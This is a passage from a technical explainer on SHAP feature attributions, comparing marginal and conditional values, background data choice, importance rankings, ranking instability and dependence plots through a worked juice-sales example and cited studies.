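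When two columns are identical, a tree-fitting program has no reason in the data to prefer either one. Marginal SHAP values correctly show which column it used, but a reader may mistake this arbitrary choice for a finding about sales. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) similarly criticises marginal values for putting too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical structure of the data.

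Someone could also exploit this to hide what a model depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further to avoid using the person's sex directly. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The average marginal value for sex fell to zero in the second version, although other features still carried much of the same information. The conditional values were similar for both versions.

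### The difficulty of estimating conditional values

Conditional values have the opposite weakness, because they can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts whether people will die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it among the features to explain, its conditional values were not zero, and the features that the model did use received less credit. A retailer using conditional values to check whether a model relies on a forbidden or leaking column could therefore get a false alarm.

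Conditional values also require knowing how the unknown features vary when the known ones are fixed. Three years of daily records for one shop contain about 1,095 days, about 13 of them Saturdays in December. Also matching on the size of the discount and last week's sales may leave no days. The program has to estimate what such days would look like for a great many coalitions.

In one of their methods, Aas and colleagues assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. In another, they give more weight to rows whose known values are close to those of x. Frye and colleagues train a neural network to generate plausible values for the unknown features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Any error in these estimates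 carries over into the SHAP values.

Software for computing conditional values is now fairly easy to get. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) lists two R packages, shapr and xplainfi, but notes that neither gives confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances it returns. An analyst who uses them may find it hard to tell whether a small difference between two features is real or an estimation error.

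Lee and colleagues' method, RelShap, avoids estimating the full distribution. It fills in unknown features as marginal SHAP does but excludes combinations that break a known rule. In their controlled test, it always ranked age above life stage. RelShap does not remove the disagreement over unused features. In the weekend example, each column determines the other, so enforcing the rule would again give the weekend and the adverts 10 each. The method also depends on the rules being true. If adverts coincided with weekends only by chance in a small dataset, the program could treat the coincidence as a rule.

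### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of method depends on the purpose. Marginal values suit someone who wants to know how a particular model works, such as the loan applicant, while conditional values suit someone who mainly wants to know which features carry information about the outcome.

Their example of the second purpose comes from cancer research. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a relevant gene the model had dropped could still get credit through its correlation with one the model kept.

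An elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features, achieved similar results with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the lasso took six hours on a laptop. A retailer who wants correlated features to share credit may do better to change the model than the explanation.

Marginal values are better for checking whether a sales model relies on a suspicious column. If several columns carry nearly the same information, computing both marginal and conditional values can help, since a large disagreement shows that each column's credit depends heavily on the method. Neither kind of value measures what an advert would do to sales.

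### What "interventional" means

The library's name for marginal values makes it easy to think otherwise. Its documentation adds that the "interventional" option handles dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and cites Janzing and colleagues. Their argument does use the "do" notation from causal inference:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Y here is the model's output, so this expression does not give the causal effect of a discount on sales, even though it looks like the expression for that effect. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the program, and their intervention changes only the numbers. They state that Y is not a property of the outside world. *DynSHAP* (2026) phrases the question behind marginal values as "what would the model predict if we intervened on feature X?"

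The calculation needs no causal graph of the shop because the program's inputs cause its output by design, however prices, adverts and shoppers are related. In the weekend example, changing A from 1 to 0 leaves the forecast at 140, so the adverts' marginal value is zero.

Two different shops could produce that result. In one, people buy 40 more cartons at weekends and ignore the adverts. In the other, the adverts bring in all 40 and the weekend makes no difference. Both shops would have the same sales table, and a program could fit f = 100 + 40W to either. Cancelling the adverts would not change sales in the first shop but would reduce them by 40 cartons a day in the second. The adverts' marginal value is zero in both shops and their conditional value is 10 in both, so neither value shows what cancelling them would do.

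An actual intervention can also change other features. For example, cancelling adverts may reduce the number of visitors. Some versions of SHAP use a causal graph to represent these changes, but the marginal calculation just takes the values of the left-out features from the background rows.

### Choosing the background rows

An analyst who chooses marginal values still has to decide which rows to use as background data. Those rows set the baseline for the comparison that every SHAP value describes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background dataset changes the distribution that SHAP approximates. The resulting differences would remain even with unlimited computing time.

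The earlier juice model, f = 100 + 20D + 40W + 20DW, forecasts 180 cartons for a discounted weekend day. With three different backgrounds, the same forecast has these marginal SHAP values:

| Background rows | Baseline | SHAP value of the discount | SHAP value of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of day equally | 135 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Only full-price weekdays | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Only full-price weekend days | 140 | 40 | 0 |

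If the background contains only ordinary weekdays, the SHAP values add up to 80 cartons, the difference between this forecast and the forecast for such a day. The discount gets the 20 cartons it adds to the forecast on a weekday plus half of the 20 from the interaction. If the background contains only full-price weekend days, the weekend gets nothing, because every background row is also a weekend day. The discount then gets the full 40 cartons it adds to the model's forecast on a weekend.

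All three rows of the table are correct answers to different questions. Someone planning stock may want to know why Saturday differs from an ordinary weekday, while someone checking the model's response to a discount would learn more from comparing that Saturday with other Saturdays. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) similarly explains each unusual energy reading using background rows that resemble it.

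A single reference row is faster because the model runs only once per coalition, but a suitable row may be hard to choose. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the results. A price of zero is an extreme offer, and an average promotion flag, such as 0.3, does not match any real day.

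When the background is a random sample, SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 rows. According to Filom and colleagues, the mean squared error of the estimated values is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows, so going from 100 to 1,000 cuts the typical error by about two thirds. A small sample could easily contain too many or too few days from the weeks before Christmas, which would shift the baseline for every forecast explained with it. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report both how they fill in missing features and what reference data they use. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a SHAP value of 40 cartons for the discount compares Saturday with an average day or with another Saturday.

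## How the importance ranking is made and what it measures

A set of SHAP values explains one forecast, and a retailer may have thousands of forecasts. The usual summary is an importance ranking, which orders the features by the mean absolute size of their SHAP values:

importance of feature i = (1/n) × Σ |φᵢ(r)|

Here φᵢ(r) is the SHAP value of feature i in row r, and the sum is over all n rows being explained.

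In the juice example, the discount's SHAP values on the four kinds of day were 17.5, 12.5, −17.5 and −12.5 cartons, so their mean absolute value is 15. The weekend's were 27.5, −27.5, 22.5 and −22.5, with a mean absolute value of 25, so the weekend ranks first. If the signs were kept, the positive and negative values would cancel and both features would score zero.

A score of 15 means that, on average, the discount moves a forecast 15 cartons away from the baseline, up or down. In this model, a discount adds an average of 30 cartons to the forecast. The score is half of that because the baseline already includes discounts on half the days.

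### Bar charts and beeswarm plots

Analysts usually show the ranking as a bar chart with one bar per feature. Each bar's length is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the rows the analyst supplies, according to the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot*. By default, the chart shows at most ten bars. It can show separate bars for groups of rows, such as weekdays and weekends. In the juice example, the discount would score 12.5 on weekdays and 17.5 at weekends.

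A bar's length doesn't show whether high values of a feature raise or lower the forecast, so a feature that raises it and one that lowers it can have equal bars. A beeswarm plot shows this direction as well. It has a line for each feature, with a dot for each row of data. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was low (blue) or high (red). Dots pile up where many rows have similar SHAP values. If high prices lower the forecast, the red dots on the price line will be on the left.

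The colours matter because the positions alone are easy to misread. Kuti-Kreszács (2024), in *Optimising Hierarchical Demand Forecasting with Explainable AI*, trained LightGBM on the weekly sales of three products from the M5 data. Last week's sales had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, and most of its individual values were negative. Kuti-Kreszács suggests that demand can drop after a strong week. But the same pattern would appear if the model forecast more after a strong week and less after a weak one. A few very strong weeks often pull average sales up, so most weeks are below average and would get negative values. Red dots on the left would support Kuti-Kreszács's explanation, while red dots on the right would support the alternative.

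Averaging also gives a low rank to features that change the forecast a lot on only a few days. Suppose a model adds 300 cartons to its Christmas Eve forecast, using a column that marks that day and interacts with nothing else. Over a year of daily rows, the column's SHAP value is about 299 on Christmas Eve and −0.8 on every other day. Its mean absolute value is only 1.6, so a feature that moves every forecast by 2 cartons would rank above it. According to its documentation, SHAP's *beeswarm plot* favours broad average impact over rare large impacts in its default order, but it can sort features by their largest absolute value instead.

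Averaging the squares of the SHAP values instead would give the Christmas Eve column a score of about 246 and the other feature a score of 4. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the mean absolute and mean squared values are the two most common ways to turn SHAP values into a global score. Both remove the sign of each SHAP value, so neither score shows whether a feature raised or lowered the predictions.

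### Sensitivity multiplied by variation

In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is b(x − mean), where b is the feature's coefficient. Its importance score is therefore the absolute value of b multiplied by the feature's mean absolute deviation, which is its average distance from its mean.

| Feature | Coefficient | Mean absolute deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −30 cartons per pound | £0.10 | 3 cartons |
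| Temperature | 1 carton per degree | 6 degrees | 6 cartons |

Temperature ranks above price only because the temperature varied a lot and the shop hardly changed its price. Cutting the price by 50p would raise this model's forecast by 15 cartons, as much as 15 extra degrees would. If the shop had varied its price three times as much and the coefficient had stayed the same, price would have scored 9 and ranked first.

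A price that never changed in the data has an importance of zero. The model could not learn how sales respond to it, and every SHAP value for it is zero because the price in each row equals the price in the background data. The importance is zero because the retailer kept the price fixed, and it would be zero however strongly shoppers would react to a change.

Yes-or-no features work the same way. If a discount adds b cartons to the forecast and runs on a share p of days, its score in a model without interactions is 2p(1 − p) × b. A discount that adds 30 cartons scores 15 if it runs on half of all days, but less than 3 if it runs on one day in twenty. Since most products are at full price on most days, promotions can easily rank low even when they change the forecast a lot on the days they run.

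### Features that carry the same information

Sales tables often describe the same thing in several columns. Suppose a table contains average sales over the past four weeks and over the past eight, and the two are almost identical. A model could use only one of them or rely on both equally, with practically the same forecasts. The marginal SHAP scores might be:

| | Four-week average | Eight-week average | Weekend |
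|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only the four-week average | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Model that uses both equally | 10 | 10 | 12 |

The weekend comes second in one ranking and first in the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied how different kinds of model divide such credit. In boosting, once the early trees have used one of two correlated features, the other has less left to explain, so the feature used first tends to stay ahead. In a random forest the trees do not depend on each other, so the credit evens out as the number of trees grows. For boosting, Caraker and colleagues derived a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two features' credit, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this predicts 5.3 times as much credit for the leading feature as for the other. Their simulations supported the direction of this prediction better than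 its size, since the number of tests using each feature differed by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

Training the same kind of model again can reorder the ranking, because chance often decides which feature ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast-cancer dataset. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected from a random order. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. Correlated features are therefore most likely to swap when their scores are also close.

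Part of this instability came from using different test rows for each model. When all the models shared the same training and test rows, the share of pairs that swapped in more than 10% of comparisons fell from 37% to 23%. In a wider survey, 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings.

If two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other must be wrong about one of the models. An analyst can either report each model's own order, which may change when the model is retrained, or report the features as tied.

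Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models when a pair of features is unstable. For their most unstable pair, averages over 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so that result may mean little. An averaged ranking also describes which features models of this kind tend to use, which may differ from those the deployed model uses.

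The top of a ranking is often steadier than the middle. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), one variable ranked first in 96 of 100 retrained models of credit-card default and second in the other four, while variables in the middle moved around. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained several kinds of model 20 times each to predict whether a shipment would travel by air. They measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Across retrainings of their two tree ensembles, the overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76, so the lists typically shared four or five features. Between different kinds of model, it averaged only 0.44, or about three shared features, although the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

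The rankings still identified features that the models used. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced the top five features with their averages, the predicted probabilities changed by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The differences between the lists therefore probably reflect real differences between the models.

Explaining more rows does not fix this. *φ-Table* (2025) compares rankings from samples of 50, 100 and 300 rows with a ranking from up to 600, and finds them already stable at the smaller sizes. The experiment varied the rows but not the model, so a ranking that is stable across samples can still change when someone retrains the model.

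### Grouping redundant and encoded columns

The shap library can show which features duplicate each other. Its clustering function trains small XGBoost models to measure how well one feature can replace another in predicting the outcome. A distance of 0 means two features are perfectly redundant, and 1 means they are independent. The bar chart joins features that are less than 0.5 apart and places them side by side. In SHAP's example, which predicts people's income from census data, the chart joins only marital status and family relationship.

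Adding this clustering to an existing chart doesn't change the lengths of the bars. In the example with two sales averages, the chart would still show 20 and 0, or 10 and 10, but the reader could see that the columns belong together. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting a total for each correlated group and describing the order within it as interchangeable.

The importance of a category such as product can also be split across many bars. Many programs cannot use a column of product names directly, so analysts turn it into one yes-or-no column per product (one-hot encoding), and each column gets its own bar. Analysts often add these columns' SHAP values together, but the result depends on whether they add them before or after taking absolute values. If three columns have values of 8, −3 and −3 in one row of data, adding first gives 2, while taking absolute values first gives 14.

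Even adding the columns' SHAP values first does not always give the value that the original category would have had. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* calls the belief that it does "a common misconception", and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) shows that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose 6 cartons of a forecast appear only when two product columns and the discount are all known. SHAP gives each of the three columns 2 cartons, so the product columns add up to 4. If product were a single feature, it and the discount would get 3 each. A correct calculation treats the columns as a group from the start. The sum is still right when the model has no interactions, and it may be close enough when they are weak.

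### Permutation importance and gain

Permutation importance shuffles one column across the held-out rows, runs the model again, and records how much its error rises. Unlike a SHAP score, it uses actual sales as well as forecasts.

Suppose the juice model's forecasts are exactly right. Shuffling the weekend column changes its value on about half the rows, and each change moves the forecast by 40 or 60 cartons. The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, rises from 0 to about 36. Shuffling the discount column raises it to about 22. The weekend column therefore ranks above the discount column, as it did with SHAP.

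Now suppose that sales do not depend on the discount, and average 110 cartons on weekdays and 160 at weekends. The model has learned a response to discounts that is not in the new data. Its forecasts are off by 10 or 20 cartons, but shuffling the discount column makes them no worse on average, so the discount's permutation importance is zero. The discount's SHAP score is still 15, because it measures how much the model uses the discount, whether or not that use makes the forecasts more accurate.

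Permutation importance has some of the same weaknesses as marginal SHAP. Shuffling a column can create rows that never occur, such as a Christmas Eve in July. It can also understate a feature's importance, because the model can still use other features correlated with it. Permutation importance can also be less stable than SHAP. On the breast-cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found 91% of feature pairs unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP.

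Tree programs also report gain, the total reduction in training error from all the tests on a feature, and sometimes a simple count of those tests. Both measures depend on how the trees are arranged. Suppose a single tree reproduces the juice model and tests the weekend first. The weekend test reduces squared error by 625, and the discount tests below it reduce it by another 250. If a tree makes the same forecasts but tests the discount first, the reductions are 650 for the weekend and 225 for the discount. Both trees have the same marginal SHAP scores, 25 for the weekend and 15 for the discount. Gain is also calculated on the training rows, so a feature's gain can increase because it helps the model memorise noise.

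### Two rankings of one Walmart model

In *Explainable Machine Learning and Necessary Condition Analysis for Product Sales Forecasting*, Nowak and Kościelniak (2026) calculated both permutation importance and SHAP scores for the same sales model. They used 33,681 daily observations from the M5 data, covering 109 combinations of product and store between July 2015 and May 2016. The dataset had 42 features, including five about price. The best of their six methods was Extra Trees, which is similar to a random forest but chooses the thresholds in its tests partly at random. Its forecasts accounted for about 59% of the variance in daily sales over the last 28 days (R² = 0.585).

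The table shows the positions of some of the main features in the two rankings. The permutation scores are increases in root mean squared error, and the SHAP scores are mean absolute SHAP values. SNAP is the US food-assistance programme.

| Feature | Permutation rank | Permutation score | SHAP rank | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56-day sales average | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.353 |
| Weekend | 2 | 0.166 | 5 | 0.127 |
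| Product | 3 | 0.136 | 3 | 0.183 |
| 28-day sales average | 4 | 0.132 | 2 | 0.319 |
| SNAP day | 5 | 0.027 | 11 | – |
| 7-day sales average | 7 | 0.017 | 7 | 0.062 |
| 14-day sales average | 8 | 0.015 | 4 | 0.164 |

Nowak and Kościelniak write that the SHAP analysis confirmed the permutation results. Both methods rank the same feature first, and eight features appear in both top tens, but the methods give quite different estimates of how much some features matter to the model. The weekend scores almost as high as the top feature by permutation but only about a third as high by SHAP. The 14-day sales average scores 9% of the top feature's value by permutation and 46% by SHAP.

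Some of the differences in rank are small enough to be noise. The permutation scores of the top two features differ by 0.001, while their standard deviations across repeated shuffles are 0.029 and 0.041. The gap between the 14-day average and the top four is much too large to be noise. One possible reason is that root mean squared error gives extra weight to large errors. If the weekend changes the forecasts a lot for a few fast sellers and very little for everything else, it will have a modest mean absolute SHAP value but a large effect on squared error. A feature that makes small adjustments to many forecasts would show the opposite pattern.

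Product's third place in the SHAP ranking is also a little uncertain. Nowak and Kościelniak combined its one-hot columns into one score but do not specify whether they added the SHAP values before or after taking absolute values. Taking absolute values first could have inflated the score, and the 14-day average is not far behind.

Past sales dominate both rankings, as they did in Kuti-Kreszács's model. The reported errors imply that these products sold an average of only about 1.2 units a day, so much of the forecasting task is distinguishing products that rarely sell from those that sell steadily. A long sales average does this well. It varies widely between products and the predictions are sensitive to it, which gives it high importance. Yesterday's sales are much noisier when a typical day has one sale or none, and they rank 10th by permutation and 15th by SHAP. Past sales also reflect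 earlier prices and promotions.

No price feature is in the top ten of either ranking. The highest by permutation is the 28-day average price, at 14th, and the highest by SHAP is the price a week earlier, at 17th. The five price columns overlap, so the importance of price may be split among them, and the product column already indicates roughly what each item costs. Prices may also have changed little over those ten months. The rankings do not show which of these reasons applies, so they are weak evidence that the model is insensitive to price and even weaker evidence that shoppers are.

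### Dropping features with low scores

Analysts also use the ranking to shorten the list of features. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes the typical procedure as ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value and keeping the top ones. If several features carry the same information and split the credit for it, each may fall below the cut-off. Dropping one of them would have little effect on the model's predictions, but dropping them all could remove information needed to predict sales.

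Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give an example in which the highest-scoring feature is the only one that can be dropped without reducing the model's fit. Sales are the sum of three independent causes, A, B and C, plus random noise. A fourth feature, S, is the sum of the same causes plus its own noise. S could be juice sales at a neighbouring shop, which respond to the same weather and holidays. Ma and Tourani define the worth of a set of features as the R² of a linear regression fitted to those features alone, and use Shapley's rule to divide the R² of the full regression among the four features. S gets 0.255 and each cause gets 0.165. Dropping S leaves the R² at 0.75, while dropping A lowers it to 0.625.

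Their result does not apply directly to the usual SHAP bar chart, because their Shapley values divide up accuracy across many refitted models. With enough data, one linear regression on all four features would give S a coefficient of about zero. S's marginal SHAP score would then also be about zero, and the chart would correctly rank it last. S would still get a nonzero score if the chart used conditional SHAP values.

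Marginal SHAP scores have a different flaw. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on every real row even though the model depends on it. Their example uses data arranged in a ring, but a small sales table can do the same. Suppose a shop has only three kinds of day, all equally common: ordinary days at full price, ordinary days at 20% off, and holidays at half price. The model's forecasts are:

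| | Full price | 20% off | Half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 90 | 110 | 100 (never happens) |
| Holiday | 250 (never happens) | 150 (never happens) | 200 |

On ordinary days the model forecasts 20 more cartons at 20% off than at full price, yet the discount's marginal SHAP value is zero on all three real kinds of day. For an ordinary full-price day, learning the price before the type of day raises the average prediction by 10 cartons, because the calculation includes the forecast of 250 for a full-price holiday. Learning the price after the type of day lowers the prediction by 10, so the two effects cancel. An analyst who trusted the bar chart would drop the discount, and the model could then no longer give different forecasts for the two kinds of ordinary day.

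Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. The rows being explained then include the combinations that never occur, and the discount's score in this example rises from 0 to about 6.7 cartons. They prove that a feature with a score of exactly zero on such rows is safe to discard.

Their guarantee is much weaker for scores that are merely small. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, a score of at most ε means that some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared difference below d²ε on the shuffled rows. With the 42 features of the Walmart study, a score of 0.001 guarantees only that this difference is below 1.76, which is already certain because it can never exceed 1. The proof also covers only how well another function could imitate the current model, not how accurately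 a retrained model would forecast sales.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that better methods exist for eliminating features. A more direct test is to retrain the model without the feature, so that it can use the remaining columns instead, and compare the held-out errors. The held-out period has to include the days when the feature matters. A test on four weeks in April and May, like the one in the Walmart study, would show no loss from dropping the Christmas Eve column.

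## How a dependence plot is made and what its shape shows

A long bar for the discount shows that the model relies heavily on it, but not whether the model forecasts more sales at 30% off than at 10% off. Analysts check this with a dependence plot, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018.

### One dot per row

A dependence plot covers one feature and has one dot for each row the analyst explains. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's value in that row, and its vertical position is the feature's SHAP value. If a Saturday had 20% off and the discount's SHAP value was 17.5 cartons, the dot is at 20 across and 17.5 up. The height is only the discount's contribution to the forecast. The forecast itself is the baseline plus the SHAP values of all the features.

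Analysts often colour the dots by a second feature. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model of mortality on data from 9,932 people, then plotted each person's blood pressure against its SHAP value. People with the same blood pressure often had different SHAP values, so the dots were spread vertically. Colouring them by age showed that high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk of death more for younger people. In a sales model, colouring the discount plot by day of the week could similarly show whether discounts raise predicted sales more at weekends.

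The colour of the points shows only one other feature at a time. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that clear patterns become hard to find when interactions between features are complex.

### Slopes, steps and gaps

If the dots rise from left to right, the model generally forecasts higher sales at higher values of the feature, and a steeper rise means a larger response. Tree ensembles change their forecasts only at the thresholds in their tests, so their plots often look like stairs. A jump between 10% and 20% off shows that the trees separate these discounts. If the shop never offered a discount in between, the data cannot show where in that range the change occurs.

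A plateau means that the model stops responding to further changes in the feature. At the right-hand edge, this may only reflect a lack of data. A tree ensemble's forecast stops changing with the discount above the highest discount threshold in its trees, and the training data may have included too few deep discounts for it to learn a higher one. Dots that thin out towards the edge are a warning of this. Even if the SHAP values there are computed exactly, they may describe a response that the model learned from one clearance week.

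Vertical spread means that rows with the same discount have different SHAP values for it. With exact marginal SHAP values, the spread comes from interactions between discount and other features in the model. With conditional SHAP values, correlation between features can also spread the dots, even if the model has no interactions.

The modeller may also have imposed the slope. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, for example, constrains its model's response to discounts, so an upward slope in a plot of that model would not be evidence that the data supported one. The paper also trains the model only on past sales events, so the plot would describe the model's response during such events and show little about ordinary weeks.

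### A dot's sign and the plot's slope

A dot above zero means the feature raised that forecast relative to the baseline, and a dot below zero means it lowered it. The slope is a better guide to which way the forecast would move if the feature changed, because a dot's position above or below zero does not show this.

Suppose a model's forecast falls by 30 cartons for each £1 increase in price, with no interactions. If the average price in the background data is £2, a price of £1.80 has a SHAP value of 6 cartons. If the analyst instead uses background data from a promotion period, when the price averaged £1.60, the same £1.80 has a SHAP value of −6 cartons. The line has the same downward slope in both plots, but it crosses zero at a different price.

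In their paper on series of models, Chen and colleagues show this shift in a mortality model. They explained the same model's predictions for the same men, aged 62 to 75, first against the general population and then against other older men. With the second background, the SHAP values for age were centred on zero because the men's ages were no longer unusual.

### Why the forecast moves by a different amount

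For the earlier discount-and-weekend model, the discount's dependence plot has only four distinct dots, two at each discount value. The table compares how much adding the discount raises the discount's dot with how much it raises the forecast.

| Change when the discount is added | Weekend | Weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Discount's SHAP value | +35 | +25 |
| Weekend feature's SHAP value | +5 | −5 |
| Forecast | +40 | +20 |

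A reader of the discount's plot would underestimate how much the forecast responds to the discount at weekends and overestimate it on weekdays. As before, the weekend feature's SHAP value accounts for the difference.

With two features and marginal SHAP values, the step in the plot is halfway between the model's average response to the discount, here 30 cartons, and its response on that kind of day. The step is therefore 35 cartons on days when the response is 40, and 25 on days when it is 20. With more features, the step also includes averages over days that share some of the row's other features.

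The plot can therefore rise while the forecast falls. Suppose a different model adds 70 cartons for a discount at weekends but takes off 10 on weekdays:

| Forecast | Full price | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 100 | 90 |
| Weekend | 140 | 210 |

If all four kinds of day are equally common, the average response to the discount is still 30 cartons. On weekdays, the discount's SHAP value rises from −5 at full price to 5 with the discount, so the weekday dots rise by 10 cartons even though the weekday forecast falls by 10. The weekend feature's SHAP value on weekdays falls by 20, from −30 to −50, and the two changes add up to the 10-carton fall in the forecast.

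Günther, Szabados and colleagues found a case like this in a boosted-tree model of heart disease (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026). They plotted the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The dots rose with age, which suggests that the patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. But when the researchers changed the patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the prediction fell. A plot for age leaves out other features' SHAP values, which can also change with age.

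### When the plot matches the forecast

A dependence plot is guaranteed to show exactly how much each row's forecast changes when the plotted feature changes only if that feature has no interactions with other features. Its SHAP value then depends on that feature alone, so all the dots lie on one curve. The plots for all the features are exact only if the model is additive, meaning its forecast is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

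Few sales models are exactly additive, so Günther and colleagues measure how close a model comes within a region of similar rows. For each feature, they take the variance of its SHAP values among rows with the same value of the feature, and average it over the region:

unexplained variance of feature j = E[ Var(φⱼ | xⱼ) ]

They prove that if this is at most ε for all d features, some additive model matches the original within the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. They build this model by replacing each feature's SHAP value with its average over rows that have the same value of that feature.

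In the original juice example, the discount's SHAP value is 17.5 or 12.5 on discounted days and −17.5 or −12.5 on the others, so its unexplained variance is 2.5² = 6.25, the same as the weekend's. The additive model forecasts 95, 125, 145 and 175 cartons where the original model forecasts 100, 120, 140 and 180. Each forecast is off by 5 cartons, so the mean squared error is 25, exactly the limit of 2² × 6.25.

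This limit, like the one for dropping features, becomes loose when there are many features. Günther and colleagues suggest measuring the error directly by fitting a curve to each feature's SHAP values and comparing the sum of the curves with the model's predictions.

Within a region, the condition has to hold for every feature, so one plot without vertical spread is not enough. If an analyst plots the discount for weekends only, all the dots at each discount value coincide, but the plot rises by 35 cartons while the forecast rises by 40. The spread that would reveal this mismatch is in the weekend feature's SHAP values.

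### The envelope on an explanation card

Günther and colleagues propose publishing SHAP plots on an "explanation card" that states which readings the plot supports. Their card for a doctor covers a patient and that patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It gives the range of each feature in that group and adds a fitted curve and two dotted lines to the dependence plot.

To draw the dotted lines, the program takes each patient in the group, varies the feature across the group's range and records the model's predictions. It then shifts the resulting curve up or down to pass through that patient's dot. At each value of the feature, the upper dotted line marks the highest of these curves and the lower line marks the lowest. If the gap between the lines is narrow, the plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with the feature. If the gap is very wide, the card includes a warning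 to the doctor that the plot does not reflect the model's response.

In the original juice example, the envelope runs from −22.5 to −7.5 at full price and from 7.5 to 22.5 with the discount. For any full-price dot, adding the discount raises the forecast by at least 20 cartons, so the plot shows the right direction. For the model that takes off 10 cartons on weekdays, the envelope runs from −45 to 15 at full price and from −15 to 45 with the discount. These ranges overlap, so a reader can't tell from the plot whether a discount raises the forecast on every day.

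Computing the envelope requires access to the model, because the SHAP values alone do not determine it. An analyst at a retailer would normally have that access, but a manager who receives only the chart would not.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

Other displays change a feature directly and record the forecast. A partial dependence plot sets the feature to a value v in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

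PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, the other features of row r)

For the original juice model, it gives 120 cartons at full price and 150 with the discount, a rise of 30. This average is correct, but it does not show that the response is twice as large at weekends. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* that the average can even be flat if the feature raises half of the forecasts and lowers the other half by the same amount.

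Individual conditional expectation curves skip the averaging and show a separate line for each row. The juice model's weekend line goes from 140 to 180, and its weekday line from 100 to 120. The lines are easier to compare if they start at the same height, so Palar and colleagues shift them all to zero at a chosen point. Differences in slope, which indicate an interaction, are then easy to see.

Palar and colleagues also compute an importance score from the curves by averaging their standard deviations. In the juice model with opposite responses, the weekend curve has a standard deviation of 35 and the weekday curve has one of 5, so the score is 20. The partial dependence curve has a standard deviation of only 15, because the opposite responses partly cancel.

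Businesses already use such curves, sometimes without calling them explanations. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a LightGBM model of promotional demand. For each product group, week and promotion, the system runs the model over a grid of values for a measure called discount pressure, which produces an individual curve. The system then simplifies the curve to a few connected points and uses it to choose promotions. SHAP values are unnecessary here because the system uses the forecast at each value.

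All these displays have the same shape when the feature has no interactions, even if the other features interact with each other. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that the feature's dependence plot is then its partial dependence plot shifted up or down, and that every individual curve is parallel to it.

Mayer illustrated the result with XGBoost models of 82,017 synthetic insurance claims. Each tree in the first model had only one test, which rules out interactions, and all the plots Mayer compared were parallel. In this model, being female raised the logarithm of a claimant's predicted claim by 0.32, which multiplies the prediction by about 1.38. The second model allowed interactions among all features except the claimant's sex and the date. The plots for those two features still matched, while the plots for the other features had vertical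 scatter.

A retailer could impose the same constraint on the discount when training XGBoost or LightGBM. The discount's dependence plot would then show the model's response exactly. But the model could no longer learn that discounts work better at weekends, and its forecasts might be less accurate.

### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

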